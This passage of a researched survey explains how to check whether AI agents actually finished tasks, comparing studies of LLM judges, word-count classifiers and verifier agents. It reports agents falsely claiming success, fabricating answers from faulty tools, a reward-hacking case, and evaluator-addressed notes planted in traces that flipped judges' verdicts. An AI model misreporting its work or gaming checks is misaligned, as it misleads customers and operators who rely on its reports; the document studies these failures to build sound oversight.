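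The trace can also contain bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents given deliberately faulty tools ended 6–26% of runs with a confident, made-up answer. The rate reached 38% when a tool returned partial data, but when a tool refused outright, the agents usually admitted failure. The agents had accepted the partial data as soon as they saw it. A judge reads the same data, so it can make the same mistake.

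### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani's June 2026 study is the most detailed examination of false success so far. Its main source is $\tau^2$-bench, a later version of $\tau$-bench, with 9,876 traces from eight model families. A program checks the final state, so what the agent says doesn't affect whether a run counts as a success.

Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching their closing messages for two sets of phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. A run was a false success if its message contained only claims of success (616 runs), an honest failure if it contained only admissions of failure (753), and ambiguous if it contained both or neither (361).

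| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 35.6% | 6.2% |

An operator should look at the last column, because nobody knows in advance which live runs have failed. A travel company using these agents could expect about one run in ten to be a false success.

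False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Extended reasoning didn't prevent false successes in the Qwen model. In the traces Advani inspected, the model used its reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The phrase search is crude but fairly reliable. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of its labels in a sample of 200. That sample left out the ambiguous runs, though, and if all of those were false successes, the overall share of false successes would rise from 36% to 56%. The search can also count a true statement as a false success. For example, a run with a missing refund gets the label even if the agent said only that the booking had been cancelled.

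In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, and Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. The phrase list probably doesn't explain the low figure, because telecom's share would still be only 21% if every ambiguous run there were a false success. Advani's explanation is plausible but untested. Telecom also has different tasks, and it is the only domain of its kind in the study, with just 15 false successes.

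On AppWorld, Advani could use the agents' status entries instead of searching for phrases. He included only the two agent designs that sometimes report failure, since the other two always write "success" when they finish. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. That share drops to about 49% if the 1,042 runs in which these two designs stopped without writing a status also count as failures. The models were old, so neither figure describes current agents.

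### Five judges, five prompts

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from true ones, using 295 $\tau^2$-bench traces split roughly equally between true successes, false successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For each trace, Advani combined a judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed the task with its confidence rating to get a single score.

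Every judge answered under five prompts, and three of them also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC each time.

| What the judge received | Average AUROC | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| The trace without the closing message | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| The whole trace and a checklist | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool outputs only | 0.54 | 0.61 |
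| The whole trace, to review turn by turn | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| The whole trace and the full specification (three judges) | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Most of these scores are close to chance, so the judges were of little use for this purpose. With about 100 traces in each group, a single AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so many of the differences between prompts could be noise.

Advani concludes from the last row that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. This conclusion rests on comparing Sonnet's score of 0.632 with the specification to its 0.640 without the closing message. But the specification was added to the whole trace, on which Sonnet had scored 0.576. Compared with the whole trace alone, adding the specification helped Sonnet and GPT-4o a little, though far from enough, and made no difference to Llama.

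A second test used 200 failed AppWorld runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. Three judges read the list of calls each agent had made, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Because all 200 runs had failed, a perfect judge would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5. The AUROC is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise unfinished work.

### Do confident words mislead the judge?

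According to Advani, judges treat surface signs of completion as evidence that the task is done. In customer service the sign is a confident closing message, and on AppWorld it is a long sequence of actions.

The judges rated failed runs that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than failed runs that ended confidently, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sensible judge would also be more certain about the runs that admitted failure, because the admission is good evidence.

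A small experiment gives better evidence. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, with the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, then each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, but it did so in only about a quarter of these cases.

Removing the closing message raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56, which suggests that confident language was not the main problem. A larger experiment with newer judges, reported in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), found no clear effect. Three models judged code patches from 21 agent configurations on 100 software issues. Each judge saw a patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's message changed the rate of false acceptance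 by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three changes are consistent with zero, but the confidence intervals do not rule out an increase of 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge.

A conversation differs from a patch in that the agent's claims make up much of the text. Still, the two experiments suggest that hiding the agent's final message does no harm but won't make a poor judge good.

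### Classifiers that count words

As an alternative to judges, Advani trained simple classifiers on labelled traces. They don't interpret the text. They count words and pairs of adjacent words, and give each one a weight by a method called TF-IDF. In the usual form of the version Advani used, the weight is

$$w = (1 + \ln f)\left(1 + \ln\frac{1+N}{1+n}\right),$$

where $f$ is how often the term occurs in this trace, $N$ is the number of traces, and $n$ is the number that contain the term. A phrase found in every trace gets little weight, and a rarer one such as "refund of" gets more. Logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each term, adds up the weighted terms, and converts the total into a probability of false success. A second classifier, XGBoost, combines 300 small decision trees instead. For AppWorld the "words" were the names of the calls, such as reading a shopping cart.

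A classifier like this can memorise details of its training data, so the result depends on how new the test data is.

| Test on $\tau^2$-bench | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of traces | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Traces from a model family not used in training | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Traces of tasks not used in training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.69 | 0.66 |
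| The same, after adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain | 0.83 | 0.54 |

A company would therefore need its own labelled traces. If it has only a couple of hundred, it should use the classifier based on word counts, because DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, did no better.

In the study, XGBoost caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs for human review. Half of those flags were correct, so about 7% of the test runs were false successes. Out of 1,000 runs, reviewers would read 100 and find 50 false successes, while about 19 others would go unnoticed. Flagging 20% of runs caught 89% of false successes, but fewer than a third of the flags were correct.

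Advani compares this with Sonnet 4.5, which caught 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, and reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many as the best judge. That comparison is unfair because Sonnet's recall and precision imply a test set in which about 45% of the runs were false successes. In such a set, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still leads comfortably on it, 0.83 to 0.64.

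Advani's choice of examples is another reason to doubt the 0.83. The false successes were selected for closing messages with phrases such as "has been" and "successfully", but the true successes could end in any words. The classifier could therefore tell the two groups apart partly by these phrases, which are among its most important features. Removing the 30 most important features barely changed the result, and neither did leaving out the closing message, but the rest of a trace also reflects whether the agent had anything to announce. A more convincing test would compare false successes only with true successes whose closing messages contain the same phrases.

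The 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful than it looks. The classifier separated false successes from honest failures, so it only identified which failed agents had claimed success. The harness can read that from the status field. An operator wants to know which claims of success are true, but the AppWorld data contained no true successes, so the 0.95 doesn't measure that.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, find that much of the reported performance of failure detectors comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer. Anyone who trains a classifier should check that it outperforms a baseline that uses only trace length. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors only on successful runs to flag unusual steps. A plain completion check caught all seven runs that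 had stopped silently, but the monitors caught only one of three fabricated results. A fabricated result may leave a trace that looks normal, without the visible gap left by an agent that stops early.

### Newer judges

Advani's five judges are all older models, and newer ones can score well above 0.65. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing traces that human experts had labelled as successes or failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.93, GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 0.92, and Haiku 5.5, a small model, reached 0.87.

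Part of the improvement must come from the task, because these traces include failures of every kind, and runs in which the agent got stuck or gave up are easier to spot than a false success. People also labeled these traces and may miss a hidden change just as a judge would, whereas in $\tau^2$-bench a program compares the state directly.

Li tested four recent judges on 1,240 customer-service conversations from the original $\tau$-bench. The judges read the company's policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and results. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failed ones but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Opus 5.5 did best overall, accepting 28% of the failed ones and rejecting 25% of the successful ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 34% of the failed ones and rejected 42% of the successful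 ones.

Averaging each judge's accuracy on failed and successful conversations gives 74% for Opus, 62% for both GPT-5 mini and Gemini, and 57% for GPT-6 Sol. For a judge that answers only yes or no, this average equals its AUROC, so three of the four are still below 0.65. These conversations include honest failures, which Advani's comparison left out. A pass from such a judge is weak evidence of success. If an agent succeeds 62% of the time, a pass from GPT-5 mini raises a run's chance of having succeeded to only about 70%.

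A policy rule partly explains GPT-6 Sol's result. The rule says that an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. One of the two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this in every conversation, but the benchmark's database check does not penalize it. The prompt asked GPT-6 Sol whether the agent completed the request and followed the policy, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of that agent's successful runs. The other agent, GPT-4o, was 9 points worse on retail tasks by the benchmark's measure but nearly 18 points better by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

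Failures by more capable agents may also be harder to catch. Li had three judges read patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent. For the typical configuration, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, and Gemini and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the configurations 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The tests are imperfect, and a separate model disagreed with their results on 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. But these disagreements were no more common for the stronger configurations, so they don't explain the trend. A company that upgrades its agents can't assume that its judge is as reliable as before.

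Reading the trace can also expose false claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot that would show it. It then added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. The judge in that study could generally identify such false claims from the tool calls. In this case, a careful reader could notice that the trace contained no snapshot.

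### What makes a judge more reliable

The judge can be shown only the tool outputs. In Advani's experiment, removing everything the agent had written raised the AUROC of three judges and lowered that of two, for an average gain of less than 0.02. This step is easy and removes the agent's claims from the record, but it needs care when the agent's task includes telling the customer something. For example, the travel company's judge has to see the confirmation email.

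*trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that looks only at the outcome with judges that examine each step. The outcome-only judge caught 34% of planted calls to the wrong tool, while the step-by-step judges caught all of them. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt, however, brought no improvement. Reviewing each step can reveal a wrong call but not a missing refund, which doesn't appear at any step.

*A verifier can be asked about each criterion separately.* Advani's checklist didn't help, but it was a weak version of this idea because it put five general questions into one prompt, such as whether the tool results indicated success, and none named the task's requirements. Subramanian tested checklists on decision models, which are small judges that return a probability without writing text. A checklist of general and task-specific questions raised the weaker models' accuracy by 8 to 17 points on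 one benchmark, but the five strongest gained almost nothing. With one small model, Kev-4B, task-specific questions scored about 10 points higher than general ones on two benchmarks and 4 points lower on another. All of these benchmarks compare written answers, so the results may not carry over to traces.

Separate questions would also have made GPT-6 Sol's rejections much easier to use. If it had answered "Was the request completed?" and "Did the agent follow the policy?" independently, the company could have ignored a style violation in a run that paid the right refund.

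*The judge should be given the right answer if there is one.* With a reference answer, eleven of Subramanian's fourteen decision models scored 90–93% on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is correct, and were statistically level with the best reasoning judges. Without it, they scored between 69% and 85%. The travel company knows that the refund should be $686, so it should give the judge that figure.

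Verifiers should quote their evidence, mostly because a program can then search the tool outputs for the quoted words and reject the verdict if they aren't there. The Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), writes a list of separate criteria, extracts the evidence for each from the relevant screenshots, and relies on the screenshots when they conflict with the agent's claims. Because this design combines several changes, we can't tell from it how much the quoting contributes.

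For the cancelled trip, the company might ask the judge, "Which tool output shows one refund of $686 for this booking? Quote it, and answer *shown*, *contradicted* or *not shown*." The company should also specify in the question that "accepted" doesn't count as evidence of the refund. The third answer is important because a typical prompt makes the judge choose TRUE or FALSE even when the trace doesn't contain the evidence. If the judge answers "not shown", the harness can query the refunds table.

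Traces can also contain text written to influence the verdict, for example on a web page an agent has opened. Subramanian took incorrect answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts of the four main generative judges and at most 4.7% for five of the decision models, but 17–49% for the other nine, so the cheapest judge may be the easiest to fool.

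### Models judging their own output

Early research on self-correction gave reasons to doubt that a model can reliably check the trace of its own work, although this would be the simplest arrangement. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) summarises this research. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own answers. The following year, Huang and colleagues found that a model's reasoning could get worse when it corrected itself without knowing the right answer, and a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no consensus that models reliably fix their mistakes without an outside signal.

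Those studies test whether a model can find its errors. Recent results are mixed on the separate question of whether a model is more lenient towards its own work than towards equally good work by another model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own output, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own output least. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research in which only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter statistical test, and a finding that strong judges often prefer their own answers on verifiable tasks because those answers are right.

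Self-preference seems to depend on the type of judgement. The four models in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* showed little or no reluctance to accept changes to their own drafts when a program could verify the correction. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found the bias when judges graded against a detailed rubric, and on medical and coding questions it grew with the length of the answer. That is a little worrying for checks that read traces, because traces are long.

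How a model treats its own wrong answers matters most for a completion check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined this with questions about medical images and found that, on average, models favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. In Li's customer-service data, Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards failures by the Claude agent, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini were too, so bias towards models from the same family can't be the whole explanation.

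This evidence doesn't show that models generally overrate their own work. Using a different model as the judge is still safer, because the model that took "accepted" to mean "refunded" while doing the work may well read it the same way when checking.

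## Building a verifier agent that gathers its own evidence

When a trace-reading judge returns "not shown", someone still has to find out whether the refund exists. A verifier agent can do this itself, but it needs a procedure because it may look in the wrong place, accept weak evidence or change what it is checking.

1. Take the acceptance criteria as they stood before the run. The verifier may report a problem with them but may not rewrite them.
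2. List the claims to check. Each criterion is one. So is anything the agents told the customer, or each other, that somebody will act on.
3. For each claim, choose an action whose result would be different if the claim were false.
4. Perform the action, with read-only access if possible.
5. Record the action, the time and the raw output, so that someone else can repeat the check.
6. Return pass, fail or undecided for each criterion. A fail needs evidence that the run did not meet the criterion. If a query times out or the verifier lacks permission, the answer is undecided.

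Choosing the action is the hard part. The verifier can check for the refund by listing the refunds for the booking, but not by reading the confirmation email, which would contain the same words whether or not the refund exists. If the payment tool writes a row before the bank accepts the payment, the list isn't enough, and the verifier should look at the payment provider's records.

Suppose the verifier checks the failed cancellation and one of its queries times out.

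| Claim | Action that could show it false | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon booking is cancelled | Look up that booking by its number | Status "cancelled" | Pass |
| There is one refund of $686 to the card that paid | List every refund for the booking | Empty list | Fail |
| The customer has a confirmation email with the right amount | Open the message and read the recipient and amount | One message, $686 | Pass |
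| The customer's other bookings are unchanged | Compare them with the copy from before the run | Time-out | Undecided |

The run already fails because the refund is missing, but the comparison is still worth retrying because whoever repairs the run needs to know whether the June trip is intact. The email also promises that the money is on its way. No criterion covers that promise, but it belongs on the list of claims. The empty refunds list contradicts it, so the company now knows it owes the customer a correction as well as $686.

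### From claims to a certificate

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of procedure among six language-model roles. An ordinary program calls the roles, stores what they return and computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass. The verifier receives the task, the trace, the final answer, the files the worker left and, if available, a snapshot from before the run.

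An extractor first turns the run into a graph of claims. Some claims are records of tool calls, which the program copies from the trace. Others are statements that the worker's reasoning depends on, and the final claim is that the delivered result is correct. The extractor finishes before any check begins, so the outcomes of the checks can't influence which claims the verifier checks.

A compiler then lists the obligations for each claim, the conditions that must hold for it to be true. It marks whether each obligation can be settled from the trace or only from the environment state, and whether the task requires it or merely prefers it. For the final claim, the compiler receives only the task and basic information about the starting state. It doesn't receive the worker's account or files, so the worker can't reduce the task to something like "the provided tests pass".

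A critic tests the list of obligations by trying to describe a situation that meets all of them although the claim is false, or one in which the claim is true but an obligation fails. For example, cancelling the June trip along with the Lisbon one would meet the travel company's original three criteria, but the claim would be false. The compiler repairs the list in response, and if a counterexample still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

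Three more roles handle the evidence. An "oracle" proposes a way to check each obligation, an executor runs the check in a saved copy of the environment, and a "judger" reviews whether the check tested the obligation and ran properly. The judger can order up to three re-runs. Evidence from the trace can't settle an obligation about the environment state. Weak evidence may support a claim but can't refute one.

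The program combines the reviewed evidence into a certificate with one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When the program returns it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every obligation holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the environment state |
| Supported | Every obligation holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Everything the verifier could check holds, but at least one check was impossible |
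| Unverified | A check broke down, or all the evidence comes from the trace |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition does not hold |

A worker can make a mistake in its reasoning and still reach a correct result, so the verifier checks the requirements for the final claim separately. If the payment agent's notes contained a wrong figure but the right refund reached the card, the run could still pass. The certificate keeps the evidence so that anyone who doubts the verdict can repeat the checks.

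### Did the certificates pick better runs?

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. They took 445 recorded runs, five for each of 89 tasks, and replayed the commands to rebuild the files each run had left. For each task, the verifier had to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's tests. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and none had on 3, so the verifier's choice could affect the result on only the other 36.

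The verifier agent succeeded on 30 of the tasks. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, LLM-as-a-Verifier succeeded on 24. That method compares traces in pairs and never looks at the files. The best result published by LLM-as-a-Verifier's developers, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, corresponds to about 28 tasks, so the verifier agent leads its strongest rival by about two.

Even that lead may partly reflect the scoring. A task counted as a success if a good run was among the top-ranked ones, including ties. Certificates with five possible verdicts will tie much more often than finely graded scores. A verifier that returned "verified" for all five runs would get full credit for a task without telling them apart.

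The six misses had three causes. In two, the verifier accepted a failed run because it relied on evidence from the worker. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the answer against the database the worker had repaired. In two others, the verifier rejected the only good run because it read the task too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the verifier objected that the program also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python. In the last two, the verifier could not run the decisive checks. One check needed an image-recognition model that the verifier's isolated environment couldn't handle.

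The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which must together satisfy a given equation. After trying 4,083 matrices, the executor found one, with entries as large as 5.4 × 10²³, for which rounding errors made the program's answer break the equation. The benchmark tests correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the test instead of doing the task. "Numerical bug" seems just as good a description, although the worker delivered the code after its own stress test had revealed a similar failure.

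### Checking while the agent works

In a second experiment, the worker submitted claims to the verifier during the run and received counterexamples to the false ones. The worker and the verifier used the same model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath sample (very hard maths problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
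| CyberGym subset (triggering known software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one maths problem, the worker's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that this answer was wrong, and the worker corrected it.

Across the three benchmarks, the worker solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, even though each task ran only once per condition. It's less clear how much of the gain came from the evidence the verifier gathered. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, a stop hook returned the worker to the task up to three times if it tried to finish without a certificate, and the verifier increased the running time about tenfold. An agent told to keep working for as long might also have improved, as the plain Ralph loop did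 in Zenith's tests. CyberGym had no stop hook, and both versions had the same two-hour limit, so extra time is a weaker explanation there.

Sun and colleagues estimate that a run costs about $0.02 and takes about three minutes to produce, but certifying one took tens of minutes. A travel company would struggle to justify that much time for a routine cancellation that a few database queries can check.

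### Finding the evidence in screenshots

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which is strictly speaking an LLM judge because it never uses the browser. But many of its developers' lessons about writing criteria also apply to verifier agents.

The verifier starts with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. The developers estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people. Early rubrics included requirements that nobody had stated. For a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, one rubric deducted points for missing ticket prices and web links, which caused a good run to fail. Other rubrics deducted points for the same mistake more than once, for example for choosing the wrong neighbourhood and again for searching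 for hotels there.

When a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. The Universal Verifier therefore writes the rubric from the task alone, before it receives the trace. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, if a user asks for the price of a window seat on a certain flight, the criterion for reporting that price counts only if the flight exists.

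The verifier returns a process score and an outcome. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, and it measures how well the agent acted in the circumstances. The outcome is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks a purchase and the agent reports this, the agent can earn full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. A completion check should therefore use the outcome, while the process score helps explain what went wrong.

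A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each rubric criterion, then examines the most relevant ones more closely. The verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's text and actions, and again with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have made an unsupported claim.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The screenshots show the opposite of what the agent claims | The agent reports that a business has no booking system, but its booking calendar is on the screen |
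| Fabrication | The agent makes a claim with no basis in the evidence | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot |
| Omission | The agent did not look at everything it needed | The agent names the top ice-hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its divisions |

Missing evidence doesn't always mean an error. If none of a business's pages offers online booking, the agent may reasonably conclude that the business doesn't have it. The verifier also separately checks for side effects, such as an agent putting a car part in the shopping cart when the user only asked to compare delivery costs.

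A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65 model calls, though most could run in parallel.

### How far people agreed with it

The developers compared the Universal Verifier with two existing judges on two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106, by Fara-7B, a small web-browsing agent.

| Verifier and model | False acceptance, first / second set | False rejection, first / second set |
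|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The verifier rarely accepted failed runs, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. The second set is the fairer test because the developers had refined the verifier on the first.

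The labels for the second set need some care, however. Two people judged each run and could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons, and the table uses the final labels. Cohen's kappa between people and verifier was 0.39 before they saw the verdict and around 0.6 afterwards. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had initially counted as successes. The claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57) depends on the final labels.

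The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these were clearly corrections, such as when an annotator had given credit to an agent that found the names of some maps but never gave them to the user. But a detailed explanation can persuade people even when it's wrong, so the verifier's real agreement with careful people may lie between the two figures.

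The verifier's advantage comes partly from its design and partly from a stronger model, although its developers credit only the design. With GPT-4o in both systems, the new design lowered false acceptance on the first set from 45% to 36% and halved false rejection, from 24% to 12%. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 then lowered false acceptance to 1% but increased false rejection. The same pipeline built around a weaker model is therefore unlikely to reach 1%.

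### A verifier that operates the interface

Screenshots can't show a file that failed to save or a setting on another page. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe VAGEN, a verifier that can use the same computer or phone as the worker. It collects evidence in stages, from cheap to expensive:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the worker did. If these settle the question, it stops.
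2. If they don't, it opens earlier screenshots that the summary suggests are relevant.
3. If it's still unsure, it runs commands or Python code, or operates the interface itself.

To buy a book, the worker has to search, order and pay, while the verifier may only need to open the order page. Cui and colleagues argue that checking is therefore easier than doing, and point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of desktop tasks but judged 83.1% of its runs correctly. These figures aren't really comparable, because a verifier has only two answers to choose from, and one that always answered "success" would have been right 55.9% of the time.

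The comparison with other verifiers is more useful. All the verifiers used Sonnet 4.5 to judge runs on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, and the accuracy below is measured against human labels.

| Verifier and its evidence | Runs by Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS, a weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL: final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| FullTrajEval: all actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 85.3% |
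| ProRe: mainly its own probing | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN: the trace first, then probing if necessary | 92.9% | 93.4% |

Judging by the precision and recall that Cui and colleagues report, VAGEN accepted about 11% of Sonnet's failed runs, compared with about 24% for FullTrajEval. On phone tasks, where VAGEN couldn't run commands or code, its lead over ProRe shrank to less than two points.

VAGEN's accuracy on Sonnet's runs was only 83.1% when measured against the benchmark's test scripts. Cui and colleagues attribute this to scripts that reject valid solutions, so they also had people label the runs. Removing VAGEN's ability to run commands and operate the interface reduced its accuracy against the scripts by 4.6 points on Sonnet's runs and 5.8 on UI-TARS's.

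VAGEN used fewer screenshots than ProRe, but it still took about 17 steps to check a run, while Sonnet took about 28 to do the task. A verifier that can control the mouse and keyboard can also change the evidence it is checking, for example by clicking "refund" to see whether the button works. Cui and colleagues found that checking mostly requires reading, so they could bar the verifier from changing files or settings, run it several times on the same machine and take a majority vote. Accuracy improved under that restriction.

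### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

A verifier agent can gather evidence about software by using it. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an evaluator in Anthropic's three-agent harness that clicks through the running application in a browser and examines the server's responses and the database. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the generator gets the work back with a description of the faults.

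Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's program, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls, so the game was unplayable. The harness's version was playable, though it had some odd physics and a wall too high to jump over.

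These were single runs, and Rajasekaran judged the results himself. The planner had also expanded the request into a much larger product, so we can't tell from the comparison what the evaluator contributed. The faults the evaluator found are better evidence. Prabaker and Wilson report that these included a routing error that had passed the unit tests but could have broken the program in production, and a logic error affecting the delete key.

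In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious paths. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his, and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the grades seemed reasonable to him. For visual design, he also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Even after tuning, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features deep in the program.

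The later music program, built with Opus 4.6, took nearly four hours and cost about $124. In the second round of testing, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. A check that the button existed would have missed this. The three rounds of testing cost about $10 in total, while the two rounds of building that followed the first test cost about $43, so a budget for a verifier needs to cover repairs as well as checks.

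The evaluator could operate the music program's controls but couldn't hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

Anthropic also found that a better generator can make the evaluator unnecessary. Opus 4.6 reliably handled some tasks that had needed a check with Opus 4.5, and on those the evaluator only added cost. The evaluator still helped on work at the edge of the model's ability. These findings are one engineer's impression, reported without error rates. Before removing an evaluator, a company should run the same tasks repeatedly without it and count the failures with a check that doesn't rely on the generator's own report.

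### How separate should the verifier be?

Giving the verifier a fresh context is the easiest form of separation, but it wasn't enough for Anthropic's evaluator, which became strict only after Rajasekaran revised its prompt. The Universal Verifier's developers report that writing the rubric in a separate step stopped the model from tailoring it to the agent's behaviour. This evidence all comes from developers' experience. Sun and colleagues did not test their system with individual roles removed, and some limits on what each role could do were only prompt instructions.

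The evidence for using a different model as the verifier is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' working-agent experiment, the verifier helped even though it used the same model as the worker. They also replaced Luna with another model, Terra, on some tasks that Luna had got wrong, a choice that favoured Terra from the start. One task was to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. Luna accepted a wrong answer because it treated the worker's ranking as the truth, whereas Terra returned "partial". In another run of the same task, Luna rejected a correct answer because no tool output showed the required version number, and Terra accepted it on other evidence. However, both models accepted the answer that relied on the worker's repaired database, and both rejected the program that imported `sys`.

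VAGEN's results don't settle the matter either. Sonnet 4.5 accepted about 11% of its own failed runs but about 5% of UI-TARS's. It may have been lenient towards its own work, or a stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot, as Li found with judges that read code patches.

Hiding the worker's reasoning from the verifier improves accuracy only slightly. VAGEN normally gives its verifier a summary of what the worker saw and did, without its plans. When Cui and colleagues gave it the full reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on Sonnet's runs and 2.2 points on UI-TARS's (about eight of 361 runs). They suggest that a weak agent's reasoning contains more false statements that can mislead the verifier. Hiding the reasoning is easy, so it's worth doing, especially when the worker is a weak model.

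Independent evidence seems to matter more than any of this. Removing VAGEN's access to the environment reduced its accuracy at least twice as much as showing it the worker's reasoning did. Changing the model did not fix the database check, because the evidence still came from the worker. For the cancelled trip, the travel company would probably do better to have the same model query the payment provider than to have a different model read the payment agent's notes.

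## Placing the checks and acting on a verdict

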